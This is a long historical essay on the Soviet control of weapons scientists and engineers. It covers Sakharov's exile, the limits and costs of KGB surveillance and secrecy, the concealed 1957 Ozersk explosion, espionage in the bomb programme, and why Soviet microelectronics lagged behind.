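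Sakharov wrote the essay *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence and Intellectual Freedom* in the evenings at Arzamas-16 in early 1968. It called for cooperation with the West and an end to censorship. Typed copies began to circulate in Moscow that spring, and the KGB soon had one. Its chairman, Yuri Andropov, asked Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the design centre, to persuade Sakharov to withdraw it. Sakharov refused. In July a Dutch newspaper and then *The New York Times* printed the essay, and the ministry barred him from Arzamas-16.

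The KGB knew about the essay before Western readers did, just as it had known what Landau said in his flat. It could not use this knowledge because Sakharov cared too little about what the state could take from him. In 1969 he gave 139,000 roubles, most of his savings, to a cancer hospital and the Soviet Red Cross.

Andrei Sakharov lost his access to state secrets in 1968 and spent the next decade in Moscow, where he campaigned for political prisoners and spoke to foreign journalists. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, officials would not let him travel to Oslo because he still knew those secrets, so his wife, Elena Bonner, accepted it for him. The state's controls failed to prevent his dissent, but nobody has shown that he ever gave foreigners technical information about weapons.

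In January 1980 Sakharov condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The police seized him on a Moscow street and flew him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where the state held him without trial for almost seven years. A policeman sat outside his flat day and night. Covering those 168 hours a week required at least four full-time officers. Other officers followed him outdoors, and KGB agents stole the manuscript of his memoirs more than once. When he went on hunger strike, hospital staff force-fed him.

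Even this did not silence him at first, because Bonner could still take his statements to Moscow by train. In 1984 a court confined her to Gorky as well. The KGB's files on the couple eventually filled more than 500 volumes, by Bonner's account, and the KGB then burned them. Gorbachev allowed the couple to return to Moscow in December 1986.

The state could treat Sakharov this way, but it could not have done the same to every cleared engineer. It may not have needed to, since other specialists could see what had happened to him. Very few weapon designers followed his example in public. Some must have been afraid and others must have disagreed with him, but we can't tell which from their silence. Tolkachev didn't dissent publicly either, but he became a spy, inspired in part by Sakharov.

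### What does it mean to catch no spies?

In 1968 a senior KGB officer in Lithuania reported that his service had not found a single planted foreign agent in the republic since 1958. The KGB could not tell whether it had deterred such agents, had missed them, or had never faced any. The same was true of saboteurs, whom it also never found.

A security service that reports no spies may have had none to catch, or it may have missed them all. If there are n spies and the service has an independent chance p of catching each one, it catches none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose Lithuania had three spies in those ten years. A poor service with a 10 percent chance of catching each would have missed all three about 73 percent of the time, and an excellent one with a 90 percent chance would have missed them all about once in a thousand times. If there were no spies, both would have reported zero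 to Moscow. The count of zero is therefore informative only to someone who already knows how good the service is.

Harrison and Zaksauskienė found that the KGB occasionally recorded its workload but hardly ever tried to measure whether its work was effective. In the late 1960s, only about one informer in four produced a useful warning in a given year, and very few cases led to prosecution. These numbers would be low if the republic had little to report or if the police were inattentive, so they do not show whether the controls worked.

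KGB officers also had a reason to report threats. The local KGB had no major weapons plants to protect, so it justified its industrial security department by pointing to about 2,000 politically unreliable workers. Its reports kept describing more hostile activity in the 1970s, even as relations with the West improved. Grybkauskas suspects that it was protecting its budget.

Democratic governments have the same difficulty. Harrison and Zaksauskienė point to the FBI, which investigated suspected sabotage during the Second World War and the wars in Korea and Vietnam and almost never found any. Most cases turned out to involve labour disputes, angry employees, children or dishonest suppliers.

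Two ways to check a security service are to have people pose as spies or intruders and to read the other side's files. Greenpeace activists in effect ran the first kind of check, though nobody had asked them to, when they walked through a hole in Zheleznogorsk's fence in 2002. The CIA's records on Tolkachev show that he stole secrets for six years despite his institute's guards, passes and library cards.

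The known cases are a biased sample, however. Intelligence agencies like to publish their successes, and people who never dared to approach a foreigner left no file. The KGB did catch some important spies, including Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence colonel who gave the West information about Soviet missiles for little more than a year before he was caught.

Other cases may still be hidden. Maddrell, in *The Scientist Who Came in from the Cold*, writes that very little is known about whether Western services recruited good sources in Soviet laboratories. He does establish that Heinz Barwich, a German physicist who had been one of the three guests at "Kefirstadt", spied for the CIA in the early 1960s at an international nuclear institute near Moscow.

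After Tolkachev described the leak inquiry of April 1983, CIA headquarters reassured the Moscow station that his latest information could not have leaked, because no one outside the agency had received it until June. Royden notes that this ignored the possibility of a traitor inside the CIA, which its officers considered unthinkable until they discovered Ames.

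## What did the control cost?

Harrison and Zaksauskienė found no sign that the KGB ever looked into the hidden costs of its controls. The state paid for officers, guards and fences. Specialists and clerks spent working hours on secret paperwork, vetting kept some able people out of good jobs, and the nuclear plants harmed the health of people who lived nearby. Nobody can calculate the total, because historians have put a figure on only part of the paperwork. Specialists also lost years, and some lost their lives, in camps and prison laboratories.

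### Officers, guards and fences

Nobody has published a total for what the Soviet Union spent on controlling its weapons specialists. The nearest figure is a headcount for the Lithuanian KGB, which employed 1,218 people in 1971, roughly one for every thousand workers in the republic. Most of its informers were unpaid. Harrison and Zaksauskienė conclude that the agency's direct cost cannot have been large, but they give no sum in roubles.

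The nuclear cities must have cost far more per resident, but there is no published figure for the cost of their fences, guards and mail censors. Only a very rough guess is possible for the subsidy to residents. If about 130,000 plant workers, the number in 1999, each earned 15 to 20 percent more than they would have elsewhere, the extra pay equalled the ordinary wages of 19,500 to 26,000 people. This leaves out the better housing and food, which also went to residents who did not work at the plants. But some of the extra pay was for dangerous work in a remote place, and any country that made plutonium would have had to pay for that.

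The Soviet accounts may not show the full cost. In a review of *Secret Leviathan*, the economist Åslund (2023) highlights its evidence that most Politburo members could not see the defence budget under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982. Mikhail Gorbachev later complained that Brezhnev's successor, Yuri Andropov, who came from the KGB, had refused to show him the real economic figures. Harrison thinks that by the end even the top leaders did not know how much the country spent on defence.

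### The secrecy tax

Harrison calls the burden of handling secret papers the secrecy tax. It worked like a tax on every sale, because staff had to spend working time whenever a secret document changed hands, but it brought in no revenue.

Harrison describes how officials tracked a secret document from typing to burning. The typist noted on the back the number of copies, where each one was going and who had typed them. The sender and the recipient each entered the document in their own ledger. Important offices counted their secret papers every month, and at least two officials had to sign the result. When nobody needed the document any more, two or more officers burned it and signed a certificate. A decree from Moscow might go to every district in the country, so staff could repeat the sending and receiving hundreds of times.

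Mistakes took much longer to deal with. If a packet arrived with a page missing, the person who had signed for it gathered colleagues to write and swear a statement blaming the sender. In 1944 Stalin's war cabinet telegraphed a secret instruction to a factory manager who was away, and the local party secretary took it for safe keeping. When someone asked five years later where it was, the party secretary said he had handed it over without getting a receipt. The manager, by now a junior minister, swore he had never received it. Officials investigated for two more years and reported to Stalin's chief of staff, but could not work out who was at fault.

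The system also created secrets of its own. The ledgers were secret, so staff had to list them in inventories, which were also secret and had to be listed in later inventories. When one section of the Lithuanian KGB got a new head in June 1965, two senior lieutenants signed a six-page list of everything he was taking over. That list was secret too, so it had to go into the next inventory. The files on it held about 1,400 pages of documents, while the ledgers of incoming and outgoing letters ran to 2,600 pages.

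If each secret document leads on average to r more, and each of those leads to r more, one original results in a total of 1 + r + r² + … documents, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is less than one. If r is one third, 100 originals become 150 documents. The value of r is unknown because the archive's catalogue does not separate records of original documents from records of other records.

From Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's, American rules avoided this by leaving a reference to a classified paper unclassified as long as it did not reveal the secret itself. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order dropped that wording, and Harrison is not sure what difference it made.

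### One third of what?

Harrison used the Hoover Institution's electronic catalogue of the Lithuanian KGB archive to estimate the size of the tax. He sorted 3,433 management files by keywords in their descriptions. The sample leaves out case files on individuals.

| Years | Files | Share about handling secrets | Share about armed resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–53 | 1,992 | 8% | 76% |
| 1954–82 | 1,003 | 34% | 8% |
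| 1983–91 | 438 | 71% | 2% |

About 340 of the 1,003 KGB files from 1954 to 1982 were about handling secrets, compared with about 200 on police work, the next largest category. Those years are the best guide to ordinary times. In the early years the police were fighting Lithuanian partisans, and most of their files were about that. The files from the last period are misleading because the KGB shredded many of them as it left the country, while hundreds of ledgers that it would normally have burned survived.

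The 34 percent is therefore a share of the surviving files. Harrison and Zaksauskienė later cited the same study for the claim that complying with secrecy rules took up "one third of staff time", but the study did not measure staff time. An inventory might take a clerk one morning, while a surveillance report of the same length might take an officer months. Converting files into hours requires assuming that every kind of work produced paper at the same rate. *Costing secrecy* (Harrison 2015), a short version of the research, calls that assumption "completely speculative".

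According to the archive, about 1.3 million secret items went in and out of the Lithuanian KGB's offices in 1973, or roughly 1,000 for each employee. Processing them would have taken about 4 percent of each employee's 1,900-hour working year at five minutes per item, or about 26 percent at half an hour. Nobody knows which estimate is closer. KGB officials noticed the paperwork growing and in April 1974 urged their colleagues to write less, but Harrison found no sign that anyone took specific measures.

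The 34 percent figure may be too low even as a share of documents. The archive holds only about two ledgers a year until 1983, but 249 from 1984 and 1985. The KGB probably produced many ledgers all along and burned most of them.

Applying the figure to other Soviet organisations also means assuming that the Lithuanian KGB was typical of the KGB as a whole, which Harrison thinks is fairly safe, and that the KGB was no more secretive than a ministry or a factory, which is much harder to believe. They all had a First Department and followed the same rules, but a tractor factory had far more ordinary paperwork. A bomb-design institute was probably closer to the KGB in this respect, but no one has done a similar count for one.

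### What secrecy costs the United States

Harrison compares the Lithuanian figure with American spending in 2010, when the departments of Defense, State and Justice spent about $5.7 billion on information security and managing classified material. This was 3.1 percent of the $184.6 billion they spent on the activities concerned, mostly on staff. He concludes that the Soviet burden was about ten times as heavy.

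That comparison is shaky because it compares a share of files with a share of spending. The American figure also leaves out guards, locks and security training. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) reports a broader official estimate of $10.17 billion for the government in 2010, plus $1.25 billion for industry. If the $10.17 billion replaces Harrison's $5.7 billion, the American share rises to about 5.5 percent, and the Soviet figure is six times as large rather than ten.

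The official estimate has grown since then. infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2018) puts the cost to the government at more than $18.39 billion a year, based on the report for fiscal year 2017. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gives no total in its section on spending. The office warns that agencies' figures vary too much from year to year to support reliable conclusions. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, $714 million in 2022, $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office could not tell whether spending had changed this much or agencies had changed how they counted it.

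The number of people involved is more certain. According to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, about 5.4 million people were eligible in October 2022 to see classified information or hold a sensitive post. About 5 million worked for the Defense Department or its contractors. Dividing the 2017 cost by the 5.4 million total gives about $3,400 per person per year, though the two figures are five years apart.

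Harrison estimates that 1.5 percent of Americans held security clearances in 2011, compared with 0.8 percent of people in Soviet Lithuania in 1979. Lithuania had no major weapons plants, so the share was probably higher in Soviet regions that did, such as the Urals.

The American government lacks good figures on its own security clearance system, even though it is more open than the Soviet government was. GAO checked 305 statistics on clearances from seven agencies and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete, though Americans, unlike Soviet citizens, can read about the errors.

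### Loyalty against competence

Harrison and Zaksauskienė argue that clearance also wasted talent. A factory director who needed an engineer knew that vetting was slow and might end in a refusal, so choosing someone sure to pass was safer, even if another candidate was a better engineer.

Employees had their own reasons not to seek promotion. An engineer whose uncle had been deported could not be sure what was in the KGB's files, and a promotion might lead an officer to check them. Some people in this position may have settled for dull, poorly paid jobs in order to be left alone, and others may never have bothered to get the qualifications for better ones.

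The argument draws on work by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin on why dictators surround themselves with mediocre people. A capable minister is more useful but also better at judging when to betray his ruler, so a dictator who fears betrayal enough will prefer someone less able.

Harrison and Zaksauskienė do not think this did much damage while the Soviet economy was mainly mass-producing standard goods. Its managers needed to be literate, numerate and good with people, but not brilliant. They add that American industry does not seem to have recruited the brightest people as managers in the 1950s and 1960s either. The damage would have grown later, as Western economies moved towards services and more flexible production.

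Weapons design needed rare talent from the start, so in theory control could have harmed it more. But the state often made exceptions for people it could not replace, such as Landau. Ordinary engineers were easier to replace and probably lost more opportunities.

Very little of this has been measured. The KGB's refusal rate in Lithuania was about 7 percent, but nobody has compared the people it refused with those who got the jobs instead. Nobody has counted the people who never applied, either. If those who stayed away were mostly average engineers, the loss was small, but if they included the most original people, the loss could be large despite the low refusal rate. The end of most Form 3 vetting in 1988 might have made a useful test, but the Soviet economy began to collapse soon afterwards, which would have obscured any effect on the factories.

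Some of the vetting was unnecessary. In 1963 a review cut the number of posts in Lithuanian industry and science that needed clearance by 30 percent, but the number then started growing again.

### The 1957 explosion

On 29 September 1957 a tank of highly radioactive liquid waste blew up at the plutonium plant near Ozersk. The tank's cooling system had failed, the liquid had boiled dry, and the chemical salts left behind exploded. According to figures Soviet scientists released in 1989, about 20 million curies of radioactivity escaped. Around nine tenths of it fell close to the tank. The wind carried the rest north-east, over a strip about 300 kilometres long where some 270,000 people lived.

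The wind blew away from the closed city, so the worst affected were mostly villagers outside the fence. Many were Bashkirs and Tatars who had no part in the nuclear programme and none of its privileges. A Chelyabinsk newspaper explained the glow in the sky as the northern lights. Within about ten days, the authorities moved around 1,100 people out of the most contaminated villages without telling them the real reason. The authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people, but some waited almost two years and ate contaminated local food until then.

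The Soviet government told the public nothing about the explosion for more than thirty years, and admitted it only in 1989. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the disaster in an article for *New Scientist*. Sir John Hill, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA had been collecting reports of an accident since a few years after it happened, and for much of this time it knew more than the people who had lived under the cloud. It released the reports only in 1977, after an American campaign group asked for them.

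The concealment of the explosion should count as a harm of controlling specialists. People who did not know about the fallout had no reason to avoid the local milk or to ask why they were ill, and engineers elsewhere who stored similar waste could not learn from the accident. The explosion itself should not count, since a failed cooling system can cause an accident in an open country too.

No one has a reliable figure for how many people died because of the explosion, let alone how many died because the authorities kept quiet about it. Later Russian studies of the exposed villagers found a small increase in cancer deaths at higher doses. Even with good medical records, researchers could not tell which of those people would have lived if the authorities had warned them.

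### Did secrecy weaken the state?

Harrison generalizes from these costs, arguing that a state needs some secrecy to get things done, but that beyond a certain point more secrecy makes it less capable. Soviet leaders went well past that point because secrecy also kept them in power, and they were willing to accept a less effective state for that.

His best evidence comes from 1947, when Stalin suddenly introduced long prison terms for revealing secrets by accident. The locations of labour camps were secret, but a camp commander had to tell suppliers where to send food, and he could not use the camp's bank account without saying whose it was. Either disclosure could now send him to prison. Some of the new rules were so secret that many of the officials who had to obey them were not cleared to read them.

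Harrison describes how the commanders asked their superiors to take responsibility. Officials in Moscow set up working groups and proposed one solution after another, but nobody would approve any of them. The camps kept running because everyone found ways around the law. This account is good evidence that a sudden increase in secrecy wasted time and frightened people. It does not show how much output the country lost, or how much harm the more settled rules of the 1970s did.

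Åslund admires the book but doubts that a little secrecy helps. He points out that the Nordic countries have had very open governments since the 18th century and are among the least corrupt and most capable in the world. This is a fair objection to that half of the theory, but it doesn't weaken the other half, and if anything it makes Soviet secrecy look worse.

A more hostile critic, the Russian economist Dmitry Fomin, argues in *Миф о Левиафане* ("The Myth of Leviathan", 2024) that Harrison misunderstands why the Soviet Union was secretive. Fomin blames the threat of war. He points out that the government published a great deal of economic data in the 1920s, and that the statistics began to disappear after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. Military spending rose from 2.3 percent of national output in 1930 to 8.2 percent in 1932. The last statistical yearbook before the war covered 1935.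 Publication resumed in 1957, when the country had nuclear missiles and felt safer. Britain and Germany also hid economic statistics during the Second World War.

The timing supports Fomin on published statistics but fits the internal paperwork less well. The secret departments and the party's main rules for secret documents date from the 1920s, before the military build-up he describes. Harrison finds that these rules changed little until 1991, even though censors allowed much more into print in some periods than in others. To some extent, the two men are writing about different things.

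Harrison and Fomin also disagree less about motives than Fomin suggests, since Fomin quotes Harrison's statement that Soviet leaders did not distinguish between the country's survival and the security of their regime. Fomin spends much of the article on the failings of wartime Britain, including Winston Churchill's spending on alcohol, and does not discuss the secrecy tax or the 34 percent figure. Some of his details about nuclear secrecy come from a book about the Dyatlov Pass deaths, a favourite subject of conspiracy theorists. One is the claim that the state sold cheap new clothes to people going abroad so that they would not carry radioactive dust out on their old ones.

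His explanation is still a good one for the bomb programme, which any government would have kept secret, as the United States did at Los Alamos. Fomin also credits secrecy with military benefits, such as the West's surprise at the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and its doubts about Soviet long-range missiles before the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. The military benefit of hiding the explosion from the villagers, a few days before that launch, is much harder to see. British intelligence had already traced nuclear research to the same district in 1951.

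## Could closely controlled specialists still do first-rate work?

Soviet physicists tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955 despite secret paperwork and slow vetting. Soviet chip makers worked under the same clearance system, with rules that were if anything milder, yet they fell behind the United States and stayed behind, so close control cannot fully explain either the physicists' success or the chip makers' lag.

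### How much of the bomb was stolen?

Soviet physics was strong before the security police took charge of it. Many of the leading bomb scientists came from Leningrad institutes that had grown up around the physicist Abram Ioffe. The historian David Holloway describes their work in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). By 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, had calculated that an explosive chain reaction needed only about ten kilograms of material. They used a method that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published in an ordinary journal and used in the memorandum that started the British bomb project.

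Spies then supplied much that the physicists did not know. A British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, but the German army was approaching the city and Beria suspected a trap, so nobody acted on it. Kurchatov read it about a year later and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. Klaus Fuchs later warned that plutonium atoms can split spontaneously, which ruled out the simplest kind of bomb. This was new to Soviet physicists because they had no plutonium to test.

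Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the leaked American plutonium design for their first bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Espionage saved about two years, according to some estimates cited by the Federation of American Scientists (1994). Holloway thinks the physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly.

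Even with the drawings, the Soviet Union had to build a uranium industry. Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, most of them in mining and construction. Engineers had to shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The 1949 test surprised the Americans, but it came two years later than Kurchatov had originally promised.

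Spies contributed much less to the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American concept called the "classical Super", and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs. Zeldovich's group saw the intelligence, but Igor Tamm's group, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. Sakharov proposed a different design, with layers of fissile material and fusion fuel, which became known as the "layer cake". Edward Teller had thought of something similar in the United States, but Holloway finds no evidence that intelligence influenced Sakharov. The layer cake exploded in August 1953 with the force of about 400,000 tons of TNT, whereas neither country ever got the classical Super to work.

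The layer cake could only be made so large. In November 1952 the United States had tested a device about 25 times as powerful, in which a fission explosion compressed a separate package of fusion fuel. Soviet physicists arrived at this two-stage principle after a series of American tests in 1954 and tested it in November 1955, with a yield equivalent to 1.6 million tons of TNT. Holloway rejects the suggestion, made by some writers, that they worked out the design from radioactive debris. Shortly before the 1955 test, Kurchatov, Khariton and others wrote to the leadership that they did not know whether the United States had found the same principle, but thought it probably had because of the size of the American explosions. The letter is good evidence that nobody had stolen the design for them, though knowing that much bigger bombs were possible did help.

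Secrecy also confused the participants about who had invented what. Kurchatov could not reveal the source of his intelligence reports, so he gained a reputation for brilliant intuition, and many of his scientists believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. They learned the truth only around the end of the Soviet Union. Participants' memories are therefore a poor guide to how original the first bomb was.

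### Why physicists had more freedom

In 1948 the party backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and his opponents lost their posts and laboratories. Physics seemed likely to be next. Party philosophers had attacked relativity and quantum mechanics for years as "idealist", meaning contrary to Marxist materialism. Officials planned a national conference for March 1949 and invited 600 physicists. According to Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics*, the aim was to reject both theories for good.

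Kurchatov reportedly told Beria that the bomb depended on relativity and quantum mechanics. Stalin called off the conference and told Beria to "leave them in peace", according to The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995). The exchange with Beria comes from later recollections, so its wording is uncertain. But *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) supports the explanation that Stalin acted to protect the bomb project. It argues that physicists repeatedly used the weapons project to fend off ideological attacks in the 1940s and 1950s, and so spared physics the fate of biology.

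Individual scientists benefited too. Lev Altshuler, a physicist at Sarov, openly defended genetics, and a party delegation came to investigate him. Khariton told Beria that the project needed Altshuler and confirmed it when Beria asked again, so Altshuler stayed. An ordinary vetting officer would have considered Khariton himself a hopeless candidate. He was Jewish and had taken his doctorate at Cambridge, Lenin had exiled his father, and his mother lived in Jerusalem. Yet he ran the design centre's science from 1946 to 1992. He was criticised in one personnel report for paying too much attention to people's qualifications and too little to their politics.

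Beria protected the physicists because he needed them, but he did not trust them. When Anatoly Alexandrov showed him some plutonium, Beria asked how he could know that it was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel its warmth. Beria said that someone could have heated it, so Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it did not cool down. After the 1949 test, Beria asked a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 whether the two explosions had looked alike. Although Beria could not follow the physics, he could tell whether a bomb had gone off, which made it less risky for him to let physicists settle scientific questions among themselves.

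The freedom did not extend to politics. *Dialogues about knowledge and power in totalitarian political culture* (Kojevnikov, 1999) describes a bargain in which scientists received privileges and considerable control over their own institutes, and left government to the party. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa tested the limits of this bargain in 1945, when he complained to Stalin about Beria and suggested that scientists should one day have a standing like that of the patriarchs under the tsars. Stalin did not reply, but let him resign from the bomb project's governing committee. In 1964 physicists and mathematicians helped to defeat a Lysenko ally who was standing for the Academy of Sciences. Sakharov's speech against the candidate so angered the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he threatened to dissolve the Academy. Khrushchev fell from power three months later, and his colleagues' complaints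 against him included his tactlessness towards the Academy.

The state also relaxed physicists' isolation when it was safe. Soviet nuclear scientists gave serious papers at a conference in Geneva in 1955, and the next year Kurchatov lectured in Britain on controlled fusion, which was still secret in the West. That year the government also turned a classified laboratory at Dubna, north of Moscow, into an international institute for basic research. Across the Volga, a Dubna factory made cruise missiles, with baby strollers as its official product. The factory did make 4.5 million strollers, according to Hryn'ova (2026) in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*.

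### Zelenograd and the two Americans

Zelenograd, the Soviet chip city, began in 1958 as a settlement outside Moscow, with housing and plans for light industry. That year Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit, or chip, which combined several electronic components in one piece of semiconductor. Yuri Osokin's team in Riga began producing a Soviet chip in 1962.

Alexander Shokin, who ran the Soviet electronics industry, wanted a single centre where research institutes and pilot factories would work side by side. Malashevich and Malashevich describe how he won over Khrushchev in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*. On 4 May 1962 he took Khrushchev to a small design bureau in Leningrad, where the staff had rehearsed the visit. They showed him a compact computer and a tiny radio, neither of which contained a chip. Khrushchev was impressed, and on 8 August he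 approved a decree to create the centre, initially with five institutes and three pilot factories. By the beginning of 1971, 12,800 people worked there.

The bureau's director, Filipp Staros, and his closest colleague, Iosif Berg, were really Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, American electrical engineers who had belonged to the same Communist Party cell as Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. The United States executed the Rosenbergs in 1953 for passing on atomic secrets. Sarant and Barr disappeared in 1950, lived in Czechoslovakia and reached the Soviet Union in the mid-1950s. Their identities became public decades later, partly through Soviet emigrants' stories. Physics Today (1985) reports that people in America had considered them competent but not outstanding.

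Historians disagree about how much the two Americans, Barr and Staros, contributed to Soviet microelectronics. The Computer History Museum's *The Origins of Zelenograd* presents the account of the journalist Steve Usdin, who knew Barr and gives the two men a leading role. Malashevich and Malashevich give most of the credit to Shokin and other Soviet engineers. Staros became the Zelenograd centre's deputy director for science in 1963, but according to Malashevich and Malashevich, he had expected to be director, took offence, hardly ever came to Zelenograd and lost the post in 1964.

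Both accounts depend on people with a stake in the answer. Barr was Usdin's main witness, and B. M. Malashevich worked for Angstrem, one of the Zelenograd chip makers. Malashevich (2024) also claims that microelectronics began at the same time in the Soviet Union and the United States, which is hard to accept because Osokin came four years after Kilby. Even his own witnesses disagree about Staros. One institute director said that Staros's technical influence was "zero". Another, I. N. Bukreev, mocked the legend but also said that Staros had trained Bukreev's staff and given him equipment for making thin films, without which his institute would have lost two or three years.

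Bukreev's mixed account is the most believable, since he admitted a debt to a man he plainly disliked. The Americans probably helped sell the project and gave it a useful start, but they did not bring it American chip secrets, because they had left the United States eight years before Kilby's invention. Their bureau's best-known product was a compact magnetic ferrite memory, one of which flew around the Moon. Lashevsky, Havkin and Lavrentyev (2014) report in *Integral Memory Cubes* that factories were still making these memories as spare parts in 2010 because they withstand radiation well.

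Zelenograd, a district of Moscow on a suburban railway line, was much easier to enter than Sarov. Foreigners were generally barred, but Soviet citizens could come and go. The institutes and factories kept the secrets inside their own walls, using passes and First Departments like those elsewhere.

### Why did Soviet chips fall behind?

Malashevich and Malashevich judge that Zelenograd's first products matched world standards and that it fell behind afterwards. Asia Times (2022) says that Zelenograd soon failed in its mission and that Russia has never caught up. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base a new family of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, and the first appeared in about 1972. Soviet factories also copied American chips, including the Intel 8080, an early microprocessor.

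| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1955 | 3 |
| Integrated circuit | 1958 | 1962 | 4 |
| Intel 8080 and its Soviet copy | 1974 | by 1979 | up to 5 |

The gaps are surprisingly similar, although the comparison is rough. The table compares Kilby's first working chip with the start of Soviet production, and dates of first use don't measure how many chips a factory could make or how many of them worked. Still, a delay of four or five years mattered far more for chips, because a 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949, while the number of components on an advanced chip was doubling about every two years. If a copy appears d years after the original and the best chips double in capacity every T years, the copy is behind the best by a factor of 2^(d/T). With d = 5 and T = 2, that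 factor is nearly six, and a country that only copies can shorten d but never get ahead.

Copying was also difficult. The security services obtained small numbers of foreign chips and machines, but Soviet engineers could not reproduce them exactly because their own materials and equipment were different. Sometimes they made a chip that did the same job in another way, and sometimes they designed their own. Copying was partly a response to the lag, so it cannot have been the original cause, but it probably helped make the lag permanent.

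Malashevich and Malashevich put more of the blame on Western export controls. American, European and Japanese chip firms competed with one another but could buy each other's machines and materials. COCOM, the Western countries' export-control committee, barred the Soviet Union from buying chips, measuring instruments, pure materials and precision machines, so Soviet industry had to make all of these itself. These controls were already in force when Zelenograd made its supposedly world-class first products, so they explain the later lag only if foreign equipment became more important as chips became more complex. That seems likely, since smaller components needed purer materials and more precise machines.

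The United States had also tried to deny uranium to the Soviet bomb project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, believed uranium was scarce and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the future Soviet zone of Germany. Soviet investigators found another 100 tons, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor, and prospectors then found large deposits in East Germany. Uranium turned out to be common once people looked for it, but chipmaking machines can't be obtained by prospecting.

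Weak civilian demand probably also held back Soviet chipmaking. Military and space programmes bought many of the first American chips, but American firms later sold huge numbers to makers of computers and calculators, and the experience of producing so many helped them cut costs and reduce defects. In the Soviet Union, two thirds of research spending was military, and the Nuklon chip plant in Lithuania worked mostly for the defence ministry. Without sales figures for both countries, nobody can say how much of the Soviet lag was due to weak civilian demand.

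Secrecy may have slowed the exchange of methods between Soviet factories, but it probably wasn't the main reason for their weaker results, because bomb designers worked under stricter secrecy and did better. The bomb designers also had far more money and political support, and they might have done even better with more freedom, so the comparison does not show that secrecy was harmless.

The two cases support only the limited conclusion that a few hundred excellent specialists can do first-rate work in isolation if the state will pay almost anything, the goal stays fixed and a test shows clearly whether they have succeeded. The aircraft from the prison bureaus also fit this pattern. Isolation seems to do more damage to work that needs thousands of suppliers, cheap mass production and constant improvement. But bombs and chips differed in all these ways at once, so two cases are not enough to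 show which difference mattered most.

### Are the old science cities still inventive?

The Soviet Union built or developed 95 medium-sized "science cities" in what is now Russia, each specialising in a field of research, usually a military one. Only some of them were closed. Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2022), in *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies*, find that they remain more innovative and productive than similar towns. The details below come from a draft of that paper, Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2020).

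The science cities were never typical towns, so comparing them with the rest of Russia would be misleading. The economists instead paired each one with the most similar municipality that had no science city. They measured how far apart two places were by

(x − z)ᵀ Σ^(−1/2) W Σ^(−1/2) (x − z),

where x and z are lists of the two places' characteristics. These included climate, distance from railways, population in four censuses from 1897 to 1959, and the number of defence plants in 1947. Σ adjusts for how widely the characteristics vary and how closely they are related, and W gives more weight to some of them so that the two groups match well overall. Some characteristics had to match exactly, including whether a place had been closed. The result was 79 municipalities with science cities and 61 without, since one town could serve as the match for several.

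In 2010, the share of residents with degrees was about 4.5 percentage points higher in the science cities than in their matches. Each science city also produced about 8.4 more applications to the European Patent Office than its match between 2006 and 2015, with joint inventions divided among the inventors' home towns. To explain away the patent result, a hidden advantage would have had to raise a town's odds of becoming a science city almost fivefold. But the difference is less than one application a year, and it fell from 8.4 to 3.4 over the ten years when the economists left out the 14 cities that receive special state support today. Either current support produces many of the patents or the government chose to support the most inventive cities.

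The study is weaker evidence about isolation than about putting educated people in one place. It matched closed science cities with other closed places, such as towns with military bases, so any effect of closure itself largely cancels out. It left out four of the ten nuclear cities because they had no suitable match. Cities that had worked on nuclear weapons, aircraft or rockets did not differ detectably from the others in patents, but the groups were small, and patents don't cover secret work.

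In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, Schweiger and colleagues tentatively estimate that the government would have to give highly skilled workers a subsidy of about 150 percent of the local wage to recreate this concentration of talent if people were free to live where they liked. Soviet scientists typically earned only 10 to 20 percent more than the average worker. Good housing, full shops and the state's power to tell graduates where to work helped make up the difference.

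## What happened when the controls weakened after 1991?

The Soviet state kept its weapons specialists in place with good pay, well-stocked shops, control over jobs and a closed border. Within a few years of its collapse, most of these were gone, although the fences around the closed cities stayed up. The 1990s were therefore a test of what had kept the specialists in place, but only a rough one, because so much changed at once.

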